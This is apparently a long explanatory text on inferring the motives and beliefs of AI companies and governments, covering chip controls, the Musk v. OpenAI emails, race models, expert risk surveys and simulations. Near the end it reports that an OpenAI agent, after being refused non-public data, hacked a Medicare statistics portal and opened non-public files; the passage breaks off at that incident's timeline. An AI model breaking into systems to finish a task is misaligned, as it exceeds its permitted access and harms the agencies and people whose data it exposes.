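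The US government's control over chips allowed it both to restrict sales and to license them. It had that control throughout, so the control alone can't explain why it loosened the rules. An analyst would have to look for something that changed, such as the government's view of how much the chips would help China or how much it valued the revenue.

Supporters sometimes argue that the controls give US developers more time for safety. This is true only if the controls reduce the computing power available to Chinese developers, the reduction lengthens the US lead, and US developers use some of that lead to be more careful. The last step is the most doubtful. If the leading US companies are only a few months apart, one that slows down could be overtaken by another, however far behind China is. Controls on China don't reduce that risk unless the US companies also agree to slow down or the government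 makes them.

Critics argue that controls raise the pressure to race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when one side races, its opponents become more likely to race too, and China could reasonably take a chip ban as a sign that the US is racing. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation in which the US team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chip factories are. The ruling shows that the organisers found this plausible, but it is weak evidence about what Beijing would do.

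The two claims can both be true because they refer to different periods. Suppose that without controls a US company would reach AGI in 36 months and a Chinese rival in 42. With controls, the Chinese company takes 48 months, but a more intense race leads the US company to finish in 30. The US lead has grown from six months to 18, but AGI arrives six months sooner. The controls add time for safety work only if the US company then uses more than six months of its lead to wait. An analyst who hears that controls "bought time" should ask whether the speaker means the US lead or the time before AGI, and whether anyone used that time for safety work.

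The H200 sales partly test the critics' claim. If US restrictions were the main reason for China's effort to build its own chips, loosening them should weaken that effort. In 2025, Beijing had reportedly discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that Washington allowed, which suggests that access to US chips was not enough to end the effort. This evidence is inconclusive, though, because China still depends on a US decision if Washington can withdraw the licence. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, recommends both keeping US technology from aiding China's AI development and opening diplomatic channels with China on AI. If the US did both, an analyst would find it harder to tell whether the loss of chips or the talks caused a change in Chinese policy.

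## Inferring what the actor wanted

Preferences leave fewer records than resources do, so people tend to infer them from the decision itself. An observer says that Anthropic postponed its next model because it cares about safety. When asked how she knows this, she cites the postponement. This is the circularity trap, in which someone infers a preference from an act and then uses that preference to explain the act. No outcome could have proved her wrong, because if Anthropic had gone ahead in November, she could just as easily have said that it cared more about revenue.

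Three kinds of evidence can break the circle:

- Evidence from before the decision. Suppose a chief executive writes in March that she would give up a quarter's sales to avoid a serious accident, and her company has to choose in August. The choice might contradict her note, so comparing the two is a real test.
- Choices in other situations. A company that dreads accidents should also pay for safety work that never makes the news, and turn away customers who plan to use its models dangerously.
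- What the actor gave up. A company whose model is two months behind schedule loses nothing by announcing a two-month delay for safety. One that holds back a finished model and loses customers must have wanted something more than those sales, whether or not it also meant to impress outsiders.

We can also use the size of the sacrifice to estimate how strong the preference is. In the earlier release-or-delay example, a company that delays must weigh an accident at more than 1,500. Removing one percentage point of risk is then worth more than 15 to it, so it should be willing to give up 10 for a monitoring tool that does this. If it refuses, fear of accidents probably wasn't the reason for the delay. But the figure of 1,500 holds only if the company put the risk at 4%. At 8%, any weight above 750 would be enough to justify the delay.

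### Where a state's preferences come from

Moravcsik anticipates the objection that it is trivial to say states do what they want. His answer is that preferences have sources, which an analyst can study separately from the decision. He groups them into three:

- Values and identity. People disagree about where a nation's borders belong, which political institutions are legitimate and how far the state should regulate the economy. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, for example, require services to uphold "core socialist values". A government that cared only about accidents and sales would have no reason to add that.
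- Economic interests. Companies, workers and investors press for policies that suit their position in world markets. An analyst of the H200 chip sales to China would start with Nvidia, which stood to gain from them. Nvidia had the same interest before December 2025, though, so the analyst would still have to explain the timing.
- Who is represented. Political institutions determine whose wishes count, and a narrow group in control can pass costs and risks on to everyone else. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. An explanation of this kind would compare the groups whose support the legislators needed with those whose support Newsom needed.

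The three sources lead to different predictions. If a government opposes AI regulation because of economic interests, its opposition should weaken when the industry moves elsewhere. If it opposes regulation because its supporters dislike state interference, the industry's departure should make little difference. If the cause is representation, a change in who votes or who funds campaigns should matter even if nobody's interests or values change.

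### What OpenAI's founders wanted

A company may want to make a profit, pursue a mission such as making AI benefit humanity, control the technology, or keep the respect of its staff. One decision often serves several of these aims. Building the most capable model, for example, can make money, advance the mission, keep the technology out of other hands and please ambitious researchers. To tell which aim mattered, an analyst needs to look at choices in which the aims conflict.

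A company's mission conflicts with profit when a safer product earns less, and with its desire for control when a careful rival is about to build AGI first. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with such a rival and help it, but doing so would be far better evidence that it puts mission ahead of control than the promise is. A company that wants to keep its staff's good opinion should concede the most when employees can credibly threaten to leave, as most OpenAI employees did in November 2023 after the board dismissed Altman.

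Outsiders got an unusual look at such motives in *Musk v. OpenAI*. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it $38 million. He left its board in 2018, founded the rival company xAI in 2023 and sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing its leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose. At the trial in spring 2026, lawyers showed the jury emails, diary entries and text messages (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Many dated from years before the lawsuit, when the founders had less reason to write with a judge in mind.

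The earliest evidence is an email from May 2015, before OpenAI existed, in which Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop AI development, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email, collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, suggests that Altman cared about which company controlled AI as well as about a mission.

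OpenAI's founders had a practical reason to change to a profit-making structure, so the change doesn't show on its own that they wanted profit. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, estimated that AGI would need up to $10 billion of hardware, according to emails that OpenAI published. Fortune (2024), citing the company, reported that OpenAI raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors as a nonprofit. Musk wrote that the project "needs billions per year immediately or forget it". OpenAI chose which emails to publish, and did so while Musk was suing it. In Moravcsik's terms, the new structure was a strategy, and it would have suited a founder who wanted computing power for the mission as well as one who wanted to get rich. Choices that could enrich the founders without helping the mission, such as how large a personal stake each of them sought, would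 be better evidence of what they wanted.

The evidence about control is stronger, because Musk's colleagues compared what he said with what he bargained for. He had told them he did not want to control AGI. In September 2017, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote to him that the negotiations had shown that "absolute control is extremely important to you", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. Futurism's *The goal of OpenAI is to make the future good* quotes their fear of an "AGI dictatorship". A few months later Musk proposed taking a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or folding OpenAI into Tesla, and the others refused, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. Both proposals would have given him control, which is better evidence that he wanted it than a single proposal would be. But we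 can't tell from them whether he wanted control for its own sake or because he trusted nobody else with the mission. To find out, we would need to know how he responded to an offer that protected the mission without putting him in charge.

Even close colleagues could find a founder's motives hard to read. According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, the same two co-founders asked Altman, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also asked how it connected to his political goals.

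Private writing can also correct a second-hand report. In September 2017, the board member Shivon Zilis emailed Musk that Brockman wanted to "continue with the non-profit structure". When Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to throw out Musk's fraud allegations in January 2026, she contrasted that email with a private note Brockman wrote two months later, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. Someone writing a private note has no audience to please, though the note may record a passing mood.

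Testimony was less useful than its high rank among sources would suggest, because the main witnesses had so much at stake. Musk wanted $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal. He said he had understood the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023, while OpenAI said he should have known much earlier. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reported that in closing arguments, each side's lawyers told the jury that the other side's main witness could not be believed. After the verdict, Musk said that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by "stealing a charity", and OpenAI's lead lawyer said that Musk had wanted to sabotage a competitor. The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* quotes both. Each accusation is consistent with the act it describes, but so are more charitable explanations.

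An analyst can't cite the verdict in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI as evidence of what the founders wanted, because the jury found only that Musk had sued too late. It did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure (Fortune, 2026). Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a legal analysis in Chinese, explains that the verdict form told jurors to skip the question of wrongdoing once they had found a claim too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day, 18 May 2026, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

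Musk said he would appeal, but by mid-August he had not filed a notice of appeal in this case. His antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still open, and on 1 July Gonzalez Rogers appointed another federal judge to mediate, as MLex (2026) reported.

### How companies write about safety

Public documents are much easier to obtain than founders' emails. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) studied 75 safety documents from three large chatbot companies. They used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how language makes some arrangements of power seem natural. They found that the companies spread responsibility across themselves, users and governments while leaving it unclear who was accountable. The companies presented governance as a matter of internal committees and selective calls for regulation. They described risk as broad and urgent, to be managed through constant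 monitoring, testing and gradual release. De and colleagues argue that this language makes the companies look like responsible stewards while limiting outside oversight.

This interpretation covers a small group of companies, and the method examines wording, so it cannot establish what the writers wanted. But it helps explain why these documents are weak evidence of what companies want. A company that cared deeply about accidents and one that cared only about its reputation could publish nearly the same page, and neither would give up much by doing so. "Safety" can also mean protecting teenagers from harmful advice, stopping hackers or preventing human extinction, and a company might spend heavily on one and little on another.

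A preference ranks one thing above another, and a statement that safety matters does not rank safety against anything. A statement such as "We will delay a launch by up to three months if a model fails this test" is more useful, because it specifies a sacrifice that outsiders can look for later.

### Rushed or reluctant?

A company may spend money on safety, but less than safety advocates would like. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* contrasts two explanations. A "rushed reasonable developer" shares the advocates' preferences and beliefs but is under pressure, for example because a competitor is a year behind and letting it catch up would be disastrous. A developer with "limited political will" puts much less weight on the risks, but makes concessions, up to some overall limit, because advocates have influence over it. For example, they might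 be valuable employees who could quit.

The size of the safety budget can't tell us which explanation is right. Both developers stop spending at some point, and both may choose the measures that remove the most risk for their cost. Their responses to a change in circumstances should differ more:

| What changes | Rushed developer | Reluctant developer |
|---|---|---|
| Its lead over rivals grows | Spends more on safety | Spends about the same |
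| Its safety advocates leave | Changes little | Cuts safety spending |
| A government offers an enforceable rule that slows every company equally | Supports the rule | Opposes it if it costs more than the company would concede |
| Staff find a cheap, effective measure that no outsider could see | Adopts it | Adopts it only if insiders press for it |

Redwood Research makes a version of the prediction in the first row, that a more capable developer will spend more on safety if extra progress is worth less and less to it, but adds that the effect may be weak in practice because advances leak to rivals. The other rows follow from the two descriptions. No row is conclusive alone, because a market leader might, for instance, support a common rule to hold back its competitors. Still, while any company with a rival can say it is rushed, it would have trouble maintaining that claim if its lead doubled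 and its safety work did not change.

New evidence of danger is a poor way to separate the two. The reluctant developer may share the advocate's values and differ only in believing the risk is lower, in which case good evidence would persuade it to do more.

Redwood Research also describes companies under pressure from people who judge safety differently from the advocate, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. These companies choose the least burdensome measures that will satisfy those people. An analyst would expect these measures to be easy to see and verify, whether or not they remove much risk. Redwood Research thinks this case is plausibly more important than the simple one in which advocates choose the concessions.

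### How much a rival's victory matters

The rushed developer's fear of its competitor is a preference too, and its strength can decide how much risk an actor takes. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft, model this for two states racing to use a new technology. The race works as follows:

1. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge, and may move up a level by chance after each round.
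2. In each round, both states choose whether to wait or to deploy a version of the technology. They can deploy any version up to their own level.
3. A more powerful version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state with more knowledge can deploy the same version more safely, and at the top level there is no danger left.
4. The winner gets 0, a disaster costs each state 1, and losing costs *e*, which is between 0 and 1.

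Stafford and colleagues call *e* enmity, which measures how much a state minds the other winning. Because *e* is below 1, both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why enmity matters. A disaster has a value of −100. A state that is behind will certainly lose if it waits. If it deploys the version it has, there is a 20% chance of disaster and a 40% chance of winning, and otherwise it loses. Once it has caught up, deploying the same version has a 5% chance of disaster and a 55% chance of winning, and the state has a 50% chance of winning later if it waits or if the attempt fails.

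| Position | Enmity | Waiting | Deploying | Disaster risk from the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind | 0.3 | −30 | −32 | 0% |
| Behind | 0.6 | −60 | −44 | 20% |
| Behind, with only a 10% chance of winning | 0.6 | −60 | −62 | 0% |
| Caught up | 0.3 | −15 | −11 | 5% |
| Caught up | 0.6 | −30 | −17 | 5% |

At an enmity of 0.6, catching up makes the laggard safer because it no longer has to gamble on a version it barely understands. The risk it creates falls from 20% to 5%. Even if its rival takes the same 5% risk, their combined risk is below 10%. At an enmity of 0.3, the laggard waits while it is behind, so catching up makes the race more dangerous. A laggard with poor technology also waits, however hostile it is, because gambling gives it too little chance of winning.

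Stafford and colleagues prove the same pattern in the full model, for certain ranges of risk and speed of progress. They add that a leader facing a reckless laggard may deploy sooner to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. The size of a lead, which the analyst measured as a resource, can therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how hostile the states are. Stafford and colleagues caution against concluding that outsiders should help a laggard catch up, and suggest reducing enmity may work better. In their model, lower enmity never increases the lowest risk the two states could achieve.

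The model also produces risk compensation, in which making a technology safer encourages states to use more dangerous versions of it. In one calculation, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. If deploying the most powerful version available has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, both states can hold back while one is behind, and use a less powerful version if that state catches up. Below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version they have. Cutting the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Once the states are using their most powerful versions, further safety improvements reduce the total risk. The states reach this point sooner when enmity is high, because hostile states are willing to use dangerous versions anyway.

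Using the model to explain a real decision risks circular reasoning again. A laggard that cuts corners may be very hostile, or it may believe that a disaster is unlikely, so the analyst needs evidence of enmity from outside the race. For states, that could be what each has given up to block the other in trade or territorial disputes. For companies, it could be private correspondence such as Altman's 2015 email, which shows that he minded the idea of Google winning, but not how much he minded it compared with an accident.

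## Establishing what the actor believed

To tell a hostile laggard from an optimistic one, an analyst also needs evidence of what its leaders believed when they chose. Four beliefs matter most in a safety decision, and they leave different records:

- How dangerous the system is. Internal risk thresholds are good evidence, because staff write them before a test and so record in advance which result would alarm them.
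- How soon capabilities will arrive. Look for private forecasts with dates, and for bets, such as a chip contract that pays off only if progress is fast.
- What rivals will do. Governments write intelligence estimates, and companies write assessments of their competitors.
- Whether extra time would reduce the danger. A company that believes this should have a research plan for the delay and move staff or computing power to it.

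Sworn testimony can cover all four. Public statements are weaker evidence, because an executive who predicts powerful AI may be talking to investors. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said executives soften their language for the press but "express fear privately", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans and Explain*. This is one former employee's account, which private messages could confirm or refute.

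Outsiders rarely have such records, so they use surveys instead. A survey of a profession gives only a reasonable first guess about what one of its members believes.

### How dangerous the system is

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, describes the fourth round, which the group ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The group emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues. About 10% replied, and the analysis included 1,580 respondents.

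*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the previous round of the survey and gives the wording of the question in English. Researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Other versions of the question specified a failure to control AI, or limited the period to 100 years. Depending on the version, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents put the probability above 10%.

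Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 national security practitioners and policymakers for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence, supported the work. In a third survey, from MIT and described in IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk over three rounds and saw one another's reasoning between rounds.

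| Who answered | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| National security practitioners | A catastrophe killing at least 10 million people | 40% of them gave it at least a 5% chance |
| National security practitioners | AI beyond human control, with no way to regain it, within ten years | 33% of them expected it |
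| MIT's panel, late 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, by 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks |

These results can't be averaged or ranked, because a $100 billion loss is far less severe than extinction. Summaries can also distort them. Tkeshelashvili says in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of 33%.

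The AI Impacts sample probably underrepresents the people whose decisions most need explaining, because it was drawn from venues where, Portfolio reports, frontier companies publish less and less. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects personal estimates from a few of these companies' staff. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. An analyst who left out that condition would greatly overstate his pessimism.

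A high estimate of risk also doesn't show that the belief influenced a choice, because someone can think a disaster 10% likely and still work on other problems. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio cites, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer freely.

The most direct question to ask policymakers is how much risk they would accept. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% of the practitioners put the probability of an AI catastrophe at or above the level at which they would stop pushing for US leadership in AI. Evidence about elected officials is weaker. *What Washington Says About AGI* used one AI model to research the public statements of every member of Congress and another to score the members' concern about existential risk. The author calls such summaries "inherently subjective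 and noisy", and at best they measure what members say in public.

### How soon capabilities will arrive

AI Impacts asks researchers when there will be a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their answer was 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the December 2024 round. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation instead, their answer was 2098. An analyst could call the same researchers impatient or relaxed, depending on which question the analyst cited.

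The Institute for Security and Technology reports that the national security practitioners' best guess for AGI was 2032, and that the median respondent was 90% confident it would arrive by 2040. Cybernews, a technology site, got earlier dates when it polled 103 researchers online in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The poll was small, and its definition of AGI required only the level of a well-trained person.

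Experts can also disagree widely around a median forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey about whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous math problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. An analyst who knows only that a decision-maker is an expert therefore knows little about which view she held.

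An actor can change its policy because its beliefs about timing have changed, even if its values have not. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that powerful AI was likely if current trends continued for another year or two. He also wrote that the risks, which had been hard to specify in 2023 and 2024, were now "clearly here", and gave this as his reason for moving from transparency rules to binding ones.

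### What rivals will do

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), a study of how leaders misjudge other states, the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that people fit new evidence to what they already expect. They read an ambiguous act as confirmation, and when contrary evidence arrives in small pieces, they explain away each one. Jervis did not think this was simply irrational, because most evidence is ambiguous and a scientist who dropped a theory after every odd reading would make no progress.

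Two officials can respond correctly to the same evidence and still disagree. Suppose one thinks there is an 80% chance that a rival is racing and the other thinks 20%. Both see a new data centre, which is twice as likely if the rival is racing as if it isn't. They should move to 89% and 33%. If the data centre is equally likely either way, the first official should stay at 80%, and he makes the error that Jervis described if he becomes more confident.

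Jervis also found that leaders tend to see rivals as more hostile, centralised and coordinated than they are. Leaders who arm for defence assume that the rival knows this, so they take the rival's response as aggression. They see the confusion in their own government but only the actions of another, so accidents and local initiatives look to them like parts of a plan. These tendencies do not always hold, and in the 1930s British leaders underestimated Hitler's hostility.

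The "missile gap" is a well-documented example. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, many US officials and politicians came to believe that the Soviets were pulling far ahead in intercontinental missiles. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged this belief by boasting about mass production. Photographs of parts of the country from American U-2 spy planes showed no large deployment, but anyone who expected one could answer that the planes had missed it. In June 1961 US intelligence still estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 launchers. New satellite photographs helped lower the estimate to 10 to 25 in September, and the true number was probably about four.

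The estimators had some excuse, since they were projecting what Soviet factories could build, and Moscow chose to build much less. The Air Force, which would operate the new American missiles, gave higher estimates than the Army and the Navy. An analyst who explains US policy before September 1961 has to use these estimates and not the true number. But the Kennedy administration went on expanding its missile force after it learned that the estimates were too high, so the mistaken belief can't be the whole explanation.

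### Are the US and China racing to superintelligence?

*Against racing to AGI* defines a state as racing if the main aim of its actions on frontier AI is to reach AGI before others do. This is a high standard, because many states want good AI for ordinary economic reasons.

The best evidence for a race is what American officials have written. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and the title of the government's 2025 AI plan includes the words "Winning the Race". Company leaders also describe enormous stakes. Amodei, for example, compares a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. On the Chinese side, the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, cites a plan by Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, to invest more than $53 billion in pursuit of superintelligence.

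The best evidence that the United States and China are not racing to AGI is what their governments have done. A state determined to reach AGI first should try to slow its rival, yet Washington loosened its chip controls on China. Beijing has reportedly discouraged purchases of H20 chips, which is odd for a government that wants computing power above all. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for spreading AI applications through the economy, not for reaching superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum) argues that no race to AGI is under way, though it accepts that the rhetoric has shifted towards one.

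Much of the disagreement is about who counts as "China". Wu's plan is good evidence that Alibaba wants superintelligence, but treating it as Beijing's plan would overstate how centralised China is, a mistake Jervis warned of. There is good evidence that US and Chinese companies are pursuing superintelligence and that parts of the US government believe there is a race. The evidence that Chinese leaders are racing is much weaker. Chinese planning documents that prioritised the most advanced models over applications would strengthen it considerably.

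### Which change of belief would stop a race

A false belief that a rival is racing can start a race. How easily this happens depends on what else a state believes. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. They argue that a moratorium could be in each state's own interest. The paper has not been through peer review, and two of its seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute. The model has four terms:

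- The capability gap is how far one state is ahead. At zero they are level.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, is how much better it is to win than to lose. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *W*, so at *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- Uncertainty, *σ*, is how unpredictable the contest is. When it is low, a small lead or a little extra speed nearly settles who wins.
- The cost of losing control, *C*, uses the same scale as a safe win. If *C* is 2, catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good.

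A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe for both. A state that pauses can still win, but more slowly, and then there is no danger. Let *L* be a state's chance of losing when both states do the same thing. If its rival pauses, the state should pause too when:

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/*σ*))*L* − 1

If its rival races, the state should still pause when:

*C* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.15)(e^(0.15/*σ*) − 1)*L* − 1

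The table gives the smallest *C* that satisfies each formula. The states are level, *W* is 1 and *σ* is 0.1 unless otherwise noted in the row.

| What the state believes | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| *W* is 0.7 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| *σ* is 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| It leads by 0.3 | Any *C* | Any *C* |
| It trails by 0.3 | 3.93 | 17.79 |

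In the starting case, a state that puts the badness of catastrophe (*C*) at 1 races whatever its rival does. It would match a rival's pause if it believed that losing was less bad (*W* of 0.7), that the contest was harder to predict (*σ* of 0.2), or that catastrophe was twice as bad (*C* of 2). When one state leads by 0.3 and both put *C* at 2, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

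What a state expects of its rival can matter as much as any of these. With *C* at 2 in the starting case, the payoffs are:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | −0.06 |
| Race | 0.45 | 0.13 |

Pausing gains 0.05 if the rival also pauses, and loses 0.19 if it does not. The state should therefore pause only if it is at least 79% sure that the rival will. If *C* is 5, it needs to be only 20% sure, because a state that fears catastrophe more needs less trust in its rival to justify pausing.

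The model represents some beliefs awkwardly. Roussel and colleagues describe *σ* as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one of the states always builds it. They also use a single number for both the danger of racing and the speed it provides. Doubling the danger to 30% lowers the threshold for matching a pause to 0.58, so a state is readier to match one. But it raises the threshold for pausing alone to 21.3, because the racing rival is now much faster.

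Roussel and colleagues argue that states' estimates of *C* have been rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls, new government safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, which suggests that an official act may show the beliefs of one administration rather than those of the state. Public opinion polls are even less direct evidence, because they don't measure what the people who make the decisions believe.

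### Whether extra time would reduce the danger

An actor can be very afraid of AI and still see no point in a pause. AI Impacts' survey question about the pace of AI progress comes closest to measuring this belief. In the wording given by *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, researchers chose the rate of global progress over the next five years that would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future", assuming any change would affect all projects equally. In December 2024, 34% chose a faster rate, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Given that assumption, those who rejected a slower rate must have had reasons other than fear of being overtaken, such as impatience for the benefits or doubt that the extra time would help.

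There is a respectable case for that doubt. If researchers can learn to control advanced systems only by studying them, slowing AI also slows safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much this matters. Its illustrative example reuses the 18-month period from Gan's model of competing companies and takes its 75% risk of losing control at full speed from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the example, a regulator wants to cap the monthly risk without delaying any stage by more than a year.

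1. Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so researchers have to halve the danger 5.8 times.
2. With all the company's computing power, each halving takes 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total.
3. The company has 30 months, made up of the original 18 and a year's delay.
4. If safety research is half as productive as assumed, the halvings take 34 months, and no plan can satisfy both limits.

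The plan fails if productivity is below 57% of the assumed value. At 69%, one workable plan is to spend the first year only on safety research, then follow the original schedule a year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so the company can match its original pace with an eighth of its chips instead of half. This plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe.

A pause in which nobody learns anything would make matters slightly worse in this model, because existing AI systems stay in use and pose some danger every month. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, as Gan points out, so two companies that fear AI equally could reasonably disagree about pausing. An analyst should ask what the company expected to learn during a delay and whether it assigned anyone to learn it.

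### When beliefs do not follow the evidence

Motivated reasoning means judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. People usually do this by demanding stronger evidence for bad news than for good news. If managers order three repeats of a test that a model failed but accept the first pass, that difference in standards is better evidence of bias than the conclusion they reach. Jervis was sceptical in 1976 that desires often distort what leaders see, because expectations explained many of the same errors. Investigators can distinguish the two causes when they predict opposite errors. A manager who expects a model to be dangerous but stands to profit if it is safe would overstate the danger if expectations are the cause, and understate it if desires are.

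An actor's beliefs often match its interests. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Academics were more sceptical than staff at frontier companies that AI could cause explosive growth. Company staff may believe this because their careers depend on it, but they may also have joined because they already believed it, or have seen results that academics have not. A single round of interviews can't separate these explanations, but records of what the staff believed before they were hired could.

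Overconfidence is a different fault, in which people give ranges that are too narrow, whatever outcome they hope for. In one experiment, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answer. About 43% of the right answers fell outside those ranges, instead of the expected 2%. One failed forecast can't show that an executive is overconfident, so an analyst would need a long list of the executive's dated predictions, including those that nobody remembers.

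Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, is more about choices than beliefs. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and take more risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. In one of Kahneman and Tversky's experiments, 80% of participants preferred a sure gain of 3,000 to an 80% chance of gaining 4,000. When the same amounts were losses, 92% preferred the gamble.

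Suppose a company can delay and earn 70 for certain, or release and have a 68% chance of earning 100 and otherwise earn nothing. If managers measure outcomes from zero, delay is a sure gain, and prospect theory predicts that they will choose it. If they have already promised investors 100, delay is a sure loss of 30, and they may gamble on release to avoid it. An analyst who sees only the release might conclude that they thought the model was safe. To apply the theory, the analyst has to find the reference point in a budget or launch plan written before the choice, because it is easy to invent one afterwards. Kahneman and Tversky's participants were also mostly students choosing between imaginary sums, without colleagues or a board to argue with.

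### Evidence from crisis exercises

Exercises let researchers watch people make decisions while knowing what information they have, which is rarely possible in a real crisis. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues drew on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act for governments and AI companies. They reported that races were destabilising, and that players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. The evidence is the facilitators' observations. The organisers also wrote the rules, so a player who expected a race may have learned to expect it from the game.

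In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues ran a more controlled exercise in which 214 national security experts responded to a fictional crisis between the US and China. The experts' choices broadly agreed with those of language models playing the same roles, but there were important differences in particular actions. But the crisis was military, and no player had to decide whether to stop training a model.

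Neither exercise shows how the people who run AI companies form their beliefs. No published study appears to examine how accurate these executives' private forecasts have been, or how they respond to bad test results when a launch is at stake. Companies could collect such evidence with little effort by having managers write down their estimates before each major test and keeping the records.

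## Tracing who knew what

Executives can't act on a warning that never reached them. Before attributing a decision to what they believed or wanted, an analyst should therefore draw up a record of who knew what, and when. Each row covers one occasion on which information passed from one person or body to another, and gives:

- the time, with every entry in the same time zone
- the sender and the recipient
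- the content, in the original words if possible
- what the recipient had the power to do about it

The record should list when a message arrived and when it was first read in separate rows. If a document shows only that someone knew something "by" a certain date, the record should keep the word "by", because the person may have learned it weeks earlier.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks using tools such as a web browser) was researching Australian medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it hacked into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response to the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government presented to parliament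 in November. The table combines dates from that article with dates from other press reports.

| Date in Australia | Who learned of the breach or acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Nobody, as far as the public record shows | The agent opened the files |
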